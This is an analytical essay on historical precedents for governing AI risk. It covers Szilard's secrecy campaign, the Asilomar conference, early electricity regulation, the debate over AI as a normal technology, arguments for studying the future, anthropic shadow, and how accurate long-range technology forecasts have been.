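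Röhrlich is just as sceptical of a common objection to the analogy, that peaceful and dangerous uses are easy to tell apart for nuclear technology but not for AI. She points out that most nuclear crises of this kind have been arguments about where the line between the two lies. She adds that governments adopted the safeguards they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones available. That lesson probably applies to AI even if AI and nuclear technology have nothing else in common, because it is about how governments negotiate.

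### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

People who want to prepare early for dangerous AI sometimes cite the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw nuclear weapons and tried to keep them from Nazi Germany. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, asked its researcher Katja Grace to find out whether the story was true. MIRI's *New report* (2015) recounts that Szilard patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, 11 years before the first nuclear weapon. In a chain reaction, a neutron hits an atom, which releases more neutrons that hit other atoms. Szilard persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret and warned it of bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones.

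In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, Grace asked Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, about the patent. He said that Szilard didn't know of any atom that would behave as he described. Szilard wasn't thinking of fission, the splitting of the nucleus, which scientists discovered only at the end of 1938. Much of the patent was wrong, and no experiment supported it, so other physicists had good reason to ignore him. Wellerstein thinks the patent looks visionary only to people who filter out the mistakes, which is easy in hindsight. But the five years Szilard had spent on the problem helped him see at once, when he heard about fission, that it might be the reaction he needed.

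He then tried to stop physicists from publishing anything that would help Germany build a bomb. In 1976 Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, pieced together what happened in 1939 from private papers and interviews:

- In January, Szilard suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York. Fermi answered, "Nuts!"
- On 2 February, Szilard wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot that fission might make bombs possible and that he might send a cable about secrecy later. Two days afterwards Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy.
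- In mid-March, having received no cable, Joliot's team published evidence that fission releases neutrons. A few days later Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back similar results from Columbia.
- On 31 March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled the French with a plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in friendly countries would exchange results privately. Leading physicists in Britain and the United States supported the plan, and so did Niels Bohr of Denmark.
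- In early April, the French replied that the plan was "very reasonable but comes too late", because American newspapers already had the story. Szilard explained that the story concerned a harmless side effect. Joliot decided to publish anyway.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either figure makes a chain reaction plausible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research.

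Joliot's team had several reasons to refuse. They believed in open science and thought that a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an agreement proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees. If a rival published first, they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power.

The plan needed every capable laboratory to agree, which becomes much harder as a field grows. If each laboratory independently has a 95% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them will is 77% with five laboratories but only 8% with 50.

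Secrecy worked better in 1940, when Germany was defeating France. The physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him fission papers before printing them, and his committee withheld the sensitive ones. Fermi had also agreed to keep quiet about his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they could never get enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

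MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. His best-known action, the letter he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, probably mattered less, although many accounts say it started the American bomb programme. Wellerstein told Grace that the turning point came in 1941, when British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible and persuaded senior Americans.

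Szilard's case shows that competing scientists can withhold dangerous results, but it took a world war to persuade most of them, and only a few laboratories could do the key experiments. AI has many more developers in more countries, and they would find it easier to copy Fermi's decision to withhold one measurement than to make an international agreement like Szilard's work.

### The pause in genetic engineering

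Biologists reached an agreement more quickly in the 1970s. In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg planned to put the result into living bacteria but called it off after another scientist objected. A year later a new method made it much easier to combine DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg asked scientists to pause some of these experiments, and all of them did. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules, which were stricter for riskier experiments. The main American funder of medical research made the rules a condition of its grants, and companies followed them voluntarily.

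Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, examined how closely the conference resembled efforts to prepare for advanced AI. She looked for features that make those efforts seem unlikely to succeed, such as a new kind of risk, arguments that are hard to check and little chance to learn from mistakes. Asilomar shared these to a fair degree, but she found two larger differences. Many eminent biologists were worried, whereas the people pressing for action on AI in 2015 were seldom leading researchers. The biologists were also concerned with experiments they could already do, while most work on AI risk concerned events at least 15 years away.

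Both differences have probably shrunk since then. Röhrlich notes that hundreds of AI and policy experts have signed a statement that gives controlling AI the same priority as preventing nuclear war. Anyone who now expects dangerous AI within a few years also has reason to see Asilomar as a closer match than Grace did.

It is less clear that Asilomar made anyone safer. The research turned out to be fairly harmless, so nobody knows whether the rules would have contained a dangerous organism. Biologists had relied partly on a weakened strain of *E. coli* that was not supposed to survive outside the laboratory, and it proved tougher than they thought. Grace also points out that halving the number of escapes would halve the harm from a germ that causes stomach aches. But if the germ could destroy civilisation and one escaped every month, halving the rate would delay the disaster by only about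 a month.

Many of the biologists wanted to regulate themselves before the government did, as well as to protect the public. On the last night of the conference, a law professor explained what might happen to them if their research hurt somebody, and his talk frightened them into producing recommendations the next day. Several participants noticed that scientists considered their own experiments safe and other people's risky.

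Grace found that companies followed the Asilomar rules more strictly than most universities did, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. This is evidence against the view, held by some people, that commercial pressure would make a similar agreement much harder today. It may matter more whether the people involved agree about the danger. Vermeer points out that AI researchers, including many who had signed a 2023 call for a pause, promptly ignored it. He expects such calls to fail until there is more agreement about the risks. Even geneticists have found agreement harder since the 1970s. Many called for a pause on editing human embryos that would become babies, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced that he had done it. Other researchers knew about his work and didn't stop him.

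### When scientists restrain themselves

*Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* (Loke, 2021), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, looks for other occasions when scientists or companies restrained themselves with little government involvement. Loke spent an hour or two on each of 20 leads, rated their similarity to AI development, and examined six. The most successful were the physicists' secrecy campaign and Asilomar.

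In the successful cases, an event had made the danger seem plausible. Physicists became more willing to keep secrets as the war got worse, and biologists acted after Berg's group made its hybrid DNA. Researchers in nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures, had no comparable event and failed to organise themselves. Loke also thought it helped to have a small field, a threat of government regulation, and support from journals and respected scientists.

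Loke therefore suggests that people worried about AI catastrophes connect them with current problems such as data privacy and biased algorithms. Loke also suggests that they work out in advance which events would serve as alarms, so that they are ready to act when one occurs.

The advice about privacy and bias doesn't follow from the cases. They suggest that people act when a danger seems real, but they don't suggest that talking about a milder danger will make a severe one seem real. The physicists feared a German atomic bomb and the biologists feared an epidemic of cancer, so if anything, the cases support talking directly about the worst dangers. The advice to prepare for alarms has better support, because Szilard was ready when fission was discovered.

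Loke acknowledges that the finding rests on very little evidence. If five factors had no effect on success and each were present in half of all cases, there would still be a 76% chance that at least one of them was present in both of the two most successful cases. Loke also searched for attempts at self-restraint, so the study can't show how often people saw an alarming event and did nothing.

### Electricity's early accidents

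Electricity became safer after public accidents. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died on overhead wires above a busy Manhattan street. Newspapers had been printing frightening stories about electric wires. New York made companies remove the dangerous wires, although some companies had gone to court to prevent it. Many streets went back to gas lamps that winter while the companies put their cables underground.

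Some people used the deaths to attack their competitors. Thomas Edison's company sold direct current, and he said he would like to ban his rivals' alternating current, though both kinds can kill at high voltage. He also opposed burying the wires, arguing that this would only move the deaths indoors. Gas companies encouraged the public's fear of electricity, although gas lighting also caused fires and deaths.

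Fire insurers did more lasting good. In 1881 the New York Board of Fire Underwriters issued rules for wiring, and owners who followed such rules could get cheaper insurance. This kind of work led to the first National Electrical Code in 1897.

A serious AI accident could create a similar opportunity for new rules, and companies would probably propose some that mainly hurt their rivals. People who want good rules should therefore draft them before an accident. Insurers could help with AI failures that are common and fairly cheap, because they can count the claims and charge careful customers less. Insurers in the 1880s had many fires to study, but they would have no such record to help them price insurance against an unprecedented AI catastrophe.

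Regulation can also help a technology spread. In the 1920s Britain had many small electricity suppliers and paid more for power than the United States. Parliament created a public board in 1926 to connect the best power stations in a national grid, and electricity became cheaper.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Electricity is also the usual comparison for people who expect AI to change society gradually. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for this view. They count electricity and the internet, which both transformed society, as normal technologies too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

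*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between inventing a technology, turning it into products and getting people to use it. Narayanan gives examples from software in slides with the same title. A language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product. People might first use the editor to make simple apps and only later change their habits enough to have software made specially for them. A test of the language model measures progress in invention but doesn't show whether the product is useful.

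American factories show why the last stage can take decades. Owners who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Many didn't do this until the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison opened his first power station in New York. A hospital that buys an AI system may similarly have to change its procedures, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes before it benefits much.

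The opposing view is best known from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the same month. In it, AI companies use AI to automate more and more of their own research, and each improvement helps them make the next one faster. A company can give a new model to its own researchers as soon as it works, so models could improve very quickly even if hospitals, factories and the rest of the economy take a long time to reorganise around AI.

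Suppose human researchers would need a year to develop the next generation of AI, and each generation makes research 50% faster. The second would take eight months, the third just over five, and ten generations would take less than three years. But if each generation were also 50% harder to develop than the one before, the two effects would cancel out and ten generations would take ten years. Parts of the work that AI can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish, would slow progress further. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research could go at most ten times faster.

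Electricity is a poor precedent for AI that does AI research, because power stations didn't do the research that led to better power stations. Computers are a closer precedent, since engineers have long used them to design better computers. But people still did most of that research, and *AI 2027* is about what happens when AI can do it instead.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied to their critics in a companion guide in September 2025. They argued that people can get a new AI tool immediately but still take a long time to make real use of it, according to daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They also said it is hard to find a middle position between their view and that of *AI 2027*, because the two sides start from different ideas about how technology changes society.

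*AI is Not Normal Technology* criticises a different step in their argument. A technology can spread slowly and still be unlike anything before it, so gradual change would not prove that AI is normal. This is a fair objection to the label "normal", but someone deciding how quickly to write safety rules still needs to know how fast AI will spread. The essay also argues that the United States and its allies must keep control of AI's direction. The nuclear case is a reason for caution about this, because some American officials expected a long monopoly on the atomic bomb, but the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

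In May 2026 the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi complained that people who write about human-level AI often treat it like a magic substance that will dissolve existing institutions (quoted in beSpacific's *AI as Social Technology*, 2026). Institutions might well slow the spread of AI outside the companies that make it, but they would do less to slow research inside those companies.

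This makes some of the evidence less useful than it looks. If AI companies automate much of their own work while hospitals barely change, both sides can say they expected it. How fast the models improve is a better test. If AI does a growing share of the research and progress doesn't speed up, that would be evidence against *AI 2027*. If progress keeps accelerating, Narayanan and Kapoor can still be right that hospitals will take decades to adapt, but regulators may not get the decades of small accidents that they learned from with electricity.

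## The argument for moving scholarship from the past to the future

Hawking gave no argument for preferring the study of the future, but Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have between them supplied one. It has four premises:

1. People's decisions today can change the future but not the past.
2. Scholars can learn useful things about the future before it arrives.
3. Far fewer scholars study the future than the past, so the next recruit would add more by studying the future.
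4. Some future disasters would leave nobody to learn from them.

Hanson argues for the first three and Bostrom for the fourth. Someone who accepts all four could conclude that universities should hire more people to study the future, or that they should largely stop studying the past. The second conclusion needs much stronger support.

### Hanson's case

Hanson (2016) complains in *The age of em* that people put far more effort into studying the past than the future, "even though we can't change the past". This alone is a weak reason to switch, because information matters if it improves a decision, and information about the past often does. A doctor can't change her patient's medical history, but she reads it to help her choose a treatment. Hanson's complaint has more force against historical research that no decision depends on, such as working out which official delayed a canal in 1820.

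The second premise looks doubtful because historians have documents and futurists don't. Hanson answers that futurists should describe more possibilities in less detail. They could build large computer simulations and decision trees and, as historians do, borrow findings from other fields.

Rough scenarios can be useful even if nobody knows which one will happen. Suppose a health ministry sketches ten ways a new epidemic could unfold and considers them equally likely. Spare oxygen would save many lives in eight of them, while closing airports would help in only two. The ministry has good reason to buy oxygen first. But the scenarios can cover only what somebody has thought of, and counting them gives the wrong answer if the two in which closing airports helps are in fact much more likely than the rest.

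*The Age of Em* instead works out one scenario at length, in which people scan human brains and run the copies as software. Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em [Review]* describes an economy that doubles every month or so while wages fall towards subsistence, the bare minimum needed to stay alive. Hanson relies on economic history even in this forecast, noting that wages near subsistence have been the norm in human societies.

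On the third premise, Musgrave points out that universities have departments of history but no departments of the future. The imbalance is real, although it is smaller if demographers, climate modellers and economic forecasters count as studying the future. Musgrave also notes that businesses and governments invest more readily in this work than academics do. American intelligence agencies, for example, publish reports on global trends.

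Hanson thinks scholars can start on a future problem too early, and that people should build up a field only shortly before they need it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he said it was too soon to put much effort into the risks of advanced AI. He asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of handling nuclear war or social media addiction. They would have known too little to help, and their resources would have done more good later.

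Hanson made an exception for technologies that might arrive suddenly. If the average wait is 200 years but the technology is equally likely to appear in any year, there is a 0.5% chance that it will appear next year, which he considered high enough to justify acting now. If progress is gradual, people will see concrete problems while there is still time to fix them. Hanson expected gradual progress and thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Someone who accepts his reasoning but expects human-level AI within ten years could conclude that work should start now.

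He also thought that far too many of the people who think seriously about the future focused on AI. He wanted them to spread out over many scenarios, roughly in proportion to each one's likelihood, with some extra weight for extreme consequences. So the case for moving scholars to the future can't rest only on how few people study it overall, because some scenarios may already get too much attention.

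### When nobody gets a second attempt

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce what it could achieve. He wrote that people had learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and even world wars by trial and error, because enough of them survived each one to do better next time. With an existential risk, there is "no opportunity to learn from errors," so people have to anticipate new kinds of threat and pay for prevention before anything has gone wrong. He was surprised that so little systematic work had been done on this.

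Before the first atomic bomb test, for example, some people feared that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this was physically impossible, but exploding a bomb was not a safe way to find out, so scientists at the time had to settle the question by theory. Records of accidents with ordinary explosives would not have helped much.

The argument for foresight is strongest for existential disasters, but these make up only a small share of technological mistakes. By Bostrom's definition, even a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential disaster. The bridge collapses, air crashes and shuttle losses that investigators have studied were far smaller, and people can still learn from accidents on that scale by trial and error.

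People can also learn about existential risks from the smaller failures that might precede a catastrophe, even though nobody could study the catastrophe itself afterwards. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. He uses this to argue that somebody could make a far deadlier version of smallpox.

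People may also fail to prevent what they foresee. Bostrom points out that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, but it happened anyway.

### What 81 years without a nuclear attack can show

People sometimes take comfort from a disaster's not having happened yet. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, which is 81 years. If the chance of such an attack is the same every year, *p*, and each year is independent of the others, then the chance of getting through *n* years without one is

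(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If the yearly risk of an attack were about 3.6%, the chance of going 81 years without one would be 5%. By the usual statistical standard, the record therefore rules out only yearly risks above 3.6%. That is hardly reassuring, because a yearly risk of 3.6% would make an attack about 97% likely over the next century.

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without an attack | Chance of at least one attack in the next 100 years |
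|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 0.02% | Over 99.9% |

The record is good evidence against the last row, but it barely helps distinguish between the first two, because 81 years without an attack are only about twice as likely at a yearly risk of 0.1% as at 1%. Someone who thought those two risks equally plausible in 1945 should now think the lower one about twice as likely. The difference matters a great deal, since a yearly risk of 0.1% means a 10% chance of an attack in the next century, while 1% means a 63% chance. Ruling out a yearly risk of 0.1% by this method would take about 3,000 years without an attack.

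The risk has probably varied, because arsenals and relations between governments have changed. If so, the 3.6% limit applies to the average over the 81 years, and next year's risk could be well above or below that average.

Newer technologies have shorter records, which rule out only higher levels of risk. Five years without a disaster, for example, rule out only yearly risks above 45%. The fact that nothing terrible has happened yet is therefore very weak evidence that a new technology is safe.

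Historians can improve on a simple count of years by studying near misses. Suppose they found ten occasions since 1945 when a nuclear attack was a real possibility, and judged that each had a 5% chance of ending in one. The expected number of attacks would be 0.5 over 81 years, or about 0.6% a year. The 5% would be a judgement, and hindsight bias might make it too low, because the historians know that none of the ten ended in an attack. But the estimate would still use much more information than the count of years. In this case, the best available forecast would depend on more study of the past.

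### Whether survivors underestimate the danger

Some researchers think a clean record is even less reassuring than these figures suggest, because nobody would be alive to look at the record if a disaster had killed everyone. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate risks to their own existence. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the disasters that people could not have survived to observe.

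They start with a simple model. Let *P* be the chance that a huge disaster happened during some period in the past, and let *Q* be the chance that humans would survive it. Among histories that still contain people today, the share with such a disaster is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

Dividing *P* by this share gives what they call the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − *P* + *PQ*) / *Q*

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a volcanic eruption like the one at Toba in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. They suppose that there is a 50% chance of such an eruption in every million years of human evolution, and that humans would have a 10% chance of surviving it. If 1,000 planets with people faced this risk for a million years, the volcano would erupt on 500 of them, and people would survive on 50 of those. Of the 550 planets that still had people, 50, or 9%, would have had an eruption. The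 true risk was 50%, so survivors who estimated it from their planets' histories would get a figure 5.5 times too low. As the chance of survival, *Q*, gets closer to zero, the error grows without limit. They conclude that historical estimates deserve "no confidence" for events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

They apply the idea mainly to natural dangers that people estimate from traces on Earth, such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. For instance, nobody could find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth in the last million years, because no one would have survived to look. The Moon could provide a less biased record of impacts, but its craters are difficult to date, and most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago.

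Ćirković and colleagues' calculation is correct, but their conclusion is probably wrong. They fixed the risk at 50%, whereas real survivors don't know the risk and are trying to find out. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the survivors' being alive is evidence that the risk is low, which the calculation leaves out.

Suppose there are 1,000 violent planets, where the chance of an eruption is 50%, and 1,000 calm ones, where it is 10%. As before, people have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption.

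| | Violent planets | Calm planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, people survive | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, people die out | 450 | 90 |

Before looking at any evidence, people should think they have a 50% chance of being on a violent planet. People are still alive on 550 violent planets and 910 calm ones, so their survival lowers the chance to 38%. If they then find no trace of an eruption, they must be on one of the 500 violent planets or 900 calm ones where none happened, and the chance falls to 36%.

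Now suppose that eruptions are harmless, so survival is no longer evidence of anything. People who find no trace of an eruption are still on one of the same 500 violent or 900 calm planets, so the chance that their planet is violent is again 36%. For people who find traces of one eruption, the chance is 83% whether eruptions are deadly (50 out of 60) or harmless (500 out of 600). The danger to observers therefore doesn't change what they should believe.

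Thomas accepts that survivors on violent planets see too few eruptions. But people are also less likely to survive on violent planets, and he shows that the two effects cancel out, so the historical record is a reasonable guide.

Readers of the paper, which Rose (2024) shared, tested this with their own examples. Trammell observed that people who have never seen an event will underestimate its risk if they take the past frequency of zero as their estimate. The same is true of rain in a town where it has never rained, so the error has nothing to do with survival. Lukas Finnveden used an example with two planets and found that, under one theory of how people should reason about their own existence, the chance of facing the higher risk was 38.5% instead of 35.7%. Trammell attributed the difference to a separate puzzle about that theory. Finnveden found this convincing, but thought that a more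 unusual version of the theory might still produce a real survivor effect.

Thomas's reply makes a long record of survival stronger evidence that a risk is low. Humans have existed for at least 200,000 years, which by the earlier calculation rules out a constant natural extinction risk above about 0.0015% a year, or 0.15% a century. The reply doesn't help with nuclear weapons, because 81 years is a short record with or without a survivor effect. Thomas says that there isn't much evidence when a catastrophe would be of a new kind. In a later article, *Existential Risk*, Bostrom describes these man-made dangers as "threats we have no track record of surviving". So Bostrom's argument for foresight doesn't need the anthropic shadow.

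### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, which would make the second premise false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*, he reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that no society can scientifically predict what it will discover later, so no society can scientifically predict its own history. The journalist Samuel Brittan wrote in 2005 that Popper's book on the subject, *The Poverty of Historicism*, "puts paid to all attempts at futurology".

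The argument proves less than Brittan thought. Nobody can predict a discovery in full detail without already having made it, but people can predict that somebody will probably make one without knowing its details. Szilard, for example, could warn of atomic bombs without knowing which element would sustain a chain reaction.

Some aspects of the future also depend very little on new knowledge. Demographers can estimate how many 70-year-olds there will be in 2050, because those people are already in their forties. Even Popper's argument relied on a forecast that knowledge would go on influencing history, which he thought extremely likely because it had done so in the past.

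Popper was mainly criticizing people, especially Marxists, who claimed to know where history was heading and used this to justify planning a whole society from the top. He had no objection to conditional predictions, which say that if one thing happens, another will follow. Astronomers can predict eclipses without an "if" because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, but human societies are neither. Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law of nature, because a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change. He agreed, however, that watching trends can be useful.

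Anyone who extends a graph of computing power 30 years into the future should say what has to stay the same for the trend to continue, such as how fast companies increase their spending on chips, and give a probability that it will continue.

Because the future is unpredictable, Popper proposed changing society one step at a time, so that people could notice unintended effects and correct them. This is trial and error, which Bostrom says is useless against existential risks. If both are right, people can't foresee the worst disasters or correct them afterwards, so it would be sensible to avoid steps that nobody can undo, such as releasing an organism that copies itself and spreads. People would still have to recognise those steps in advance, but that takes only a conditional prediction ("if we release it, we can't recall it"), which Popper did not object to.

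### Evidence from the past, and readers who can't check

Musgrave raises a simpler difficulty, which is that all the evidence about how human societies behave comes from the past, so writing about the future can look like "playing tennis without a net". He still thinks the right amount of effort to put into it is well above zero, because nearly everyone alive will live in the future, not the past.

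This objection counts only against studying the future instead of the past. If historians stopped collecting the cases that forecasters use for base rates, forecasters would soon have to do it themselves, probably with less skill.

Outsiders also have trouble judging claims about the future, and Hanson thinks this may be why so few academics make them. Readers can admire a historian's command of detail and careful analysis, then impress friends by repeating what they read, but they can't easily do either with a book about the year 2100. If Hanson is right, there are few futurists because readers have trouble appreciating their work, and we can infer little from their number about how useful that work would be. He offered this explanation as his best guess and said he wasn't very confident in it.

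But the same explanation is a reason to hesitate before hiring more futurists. If outsiders can't tell good work from bad, extra money may go to whoever writes most confidently. *Democratising Risk*, a critical account of research on human extinction, argues that the field hasn't settled how to compare risks supported by different amounts of evidence, or how to keep researchers' own values out of their estimates.

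Futurists can partly answer this by making claims that others can check sooner. Someone who expects surgeons to transplant laboratory-grown hearts routinely by 2050 could say what should have happened by 2030, and others could score that forecast. A good score would be some evidence of skill, although the forecaster could still be wrong about the following twenty years.

Readers probably also overestimate how well they can judge historians. They can check whether a quotation is accurate, but usually not whether the historian has found the true cause of an accident. Historical explanations and long-range forecasts both need to be tested on new cases, but readers may notice this only with forecasts.

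### One more historian or one more forecaster

The number of people already in each field matters because the first few usually take the most promising questions. Suppose that 1,000 historians study technological failures and 100 people forecast the dangers of new technology. Suppose also that the value of each field grows with the logarithm of its size, so each new recruit adds less than the one before. The next recruit then adds roughly

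value of the field ÷ number of people already in it

where the value is a constant that reflects how important the field is. If both fields are equally important, the next forecaster adds ten times as much as the next historian. Historical study would have to be more than ten times as important before the next recruit should become a historian.

The same calculation shows that replacing all the historians with forecasters would be a mistake, because each remaining historian becomes more valuable as others move to forecasting. If the two fields are equally important, people should stop moving when there are 550 in each. Even if forecasting were four times as important, 220 of the 1,100 should remain historians. The exact numbers depend on the invented formula, but some historians would remain under any formula in which forecasters need past cases and historians are better at finding them.

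Hanson compares everyone who studies the past with everyone who studies the future, which probably exaggerates the imbalance in the study of technology. Most historians work on subjects such as medieval monasteries or the causes of wars, and their work isn't expected to make machines safer. We would lose few lessons about technology if they studied the future instead, but the large number of historians doesn't show that scholars have studied past technological failures thoroughly.

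Some of the most useful historical work is also neglected, such as counting the overstretched bridges that did not collapse or reanalysing the rocket launches. Counting how often warnings about new technologies turned out to be wrong would be historical work too, but forecasters would be among the first to use the results. A funder with money for one more research post might do better to spend it on this work than on another scenario about AI.

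It is reasonable to hire some more people to study future dangers, especially disasters that would allow no second attempt, without largely giving up the study of the past. But even this assumes that forecasting needs more people. The field might be small because nobody knows how to forecast well. If forecasters of technology can't do better than guessing, hiring another will add nothing.

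## How accurate long-range technology forecasts have been

Forecasters who look decades ahead usually either extend a measured trend or ask experts what they expect. Extending a trend works only for questions with past data, such as what a solar panel will cost in 2030. Experts can also predict whether armies will use robots as scouts, even if no army has tried it. Researchers have compared both kinds of forecast with what happened later. Their figures for the share of expert forecasts that proved correct range from 14% to about 80%, and much of that spread comes from how the researchers scored the forecasts.

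### Extending a cost trend

In 1956, solar modules cost $256 per watt of output in full sunlight, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how far forecasters can trust a trend like this to continue.

They use the logarithm of the cost, which turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line. Each year's value is the previous year's value plus an average change and a random shock:

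*yₜ* = *yₜ*₋₁ + *μ* + *nₜ*

Here *y* is the logarithm of the cost, *μ* is the average yearly change (the drift), and *n* is the shock, whose typical size is *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Shocks don't fade in this model. If a silicon shortage pushes the price up by 20%, later falls start from the higher price, and nothing pulls the price back to its old trend.

To make a forecast, they take the average change over the last *m* years and continue it for *τ* more years. The average squared error, in units of *K*², should then be

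(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first *τ* comes from future shocks. The *τ*²/*m* comes from estimating the drift from only *m* years of data, because a small error in the drift grows with every year of the forecast. The fraction in front adjusts for estimating *K* as well. With 33 years of data, the typical error of a 20-year forecast is between five and six times that of a one-year forecast.

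Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then made 6,391 forecasts from earlier years in these records, each using only the six most recent annual costs and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another, so shocks accumulate faster than they would if they were independent. Once they corrected for this, the model fitted well. Some of that fit is automatic because they chose the size of the correction to match these same errors, though a single number had to work for all 20 horizons.

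Farmer and Lafond then forecast the price of solar modules in 2030. The price had been falling by about 10% a year, with *K* at 0.15. Over 17 years the logarithm of the price should fall by 1.7, so from a 2013 price of $0.82 per watt, the central forecast is 0.82 × *e*^(−1.7), or about $0.15 per watt. With the correction, the standard deviation of the logarithm is about 1.03, which gives a 95% range from $0.02 to about $1.13. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, compared with only about 1% without the correction.

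That range is so wide that it would be of little use to a factory owner who needs to know the 2030 price to within 20%, but it would be more useful to someone choosing between two technologies. For example, if a rival technology cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and didn't get cheaper, then under the model, solar is more likely than not to be cheaper after about 11 years.

The test probably overstates the method's accuracy somewhat. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies after looking at each one's full record, but a forecaster halfway through wouldn't have known which costs would keep falling. Nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, was among the 13 they dropped. They also used whatever records they could find, and technologies that companies abandon early don't leave a long series of prices. About three-quarters of the 53 are chemicals. More than 11 years ahead, costs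 tended to fall more slowly than forecast, although there were fewer long forecasts to check.

Forecasters can also use Wright's law, which ties costs to the total amount produced instead of to time. This doesn't seem to solve the problem, since *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually miss in the same direction and by a similar amount.

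Trends in a technology's use are less dependable than trends in its cost. Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar power, which suggested that it could supply 20% of energy consumption by 2027. They warned that production follows a steady exponential trend less closely than cost does, and gave no error range for the projection. With 2027 less than three months away, solar power is far below that share.

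### Grading the experts

Experts can do much worse than a trend line. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three. But one bad run of forecasts is weak evidence about experts in general. In three larger studies, researchers have tried to measure how often experts are right.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) revisits 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as "very likely" by the end of the century. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) grades forecasts made by many methods. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) takes 81 statements about land warfare in 2020 from five sources written in the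 1990s, one of them a novel.

| Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations | 33 years | A panel of technologists and futurists judged the forecast good and timely | Under 50% |
| Dated forecasts on many technologies | Up to 10 years | The event happened close to the forecast year | 38–39% |
| The same study | 11 years or more | The same | 14% |
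| 81 statements about land warfare | 20 to 30 years | A working system existed somewhere by 2020, with part marks for a near match | 76% |

Differences in scoring rules explain much of why military experts' 25-year forecasts appear five times better than other people's 15-year forecasts. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as right only if the event came within 30% of the horizon on either side of the forecast year. For a 1996 forecast that armies would have a certain kind of drone by 2020, the horizon is 24 years, so the drone would have to appear between about 2013 and 2027. If it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would give the forecast full marks, while Fye and colleagues would give it none.

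The 30% rule also allows larger errors in longer forecasts. A five-year forecast can be off by a year and a half, and a 15-year forecast by four and a half years. Long forecasts still did much worse, so a stricter standard doesn't explain the drop from 38% to 14%.

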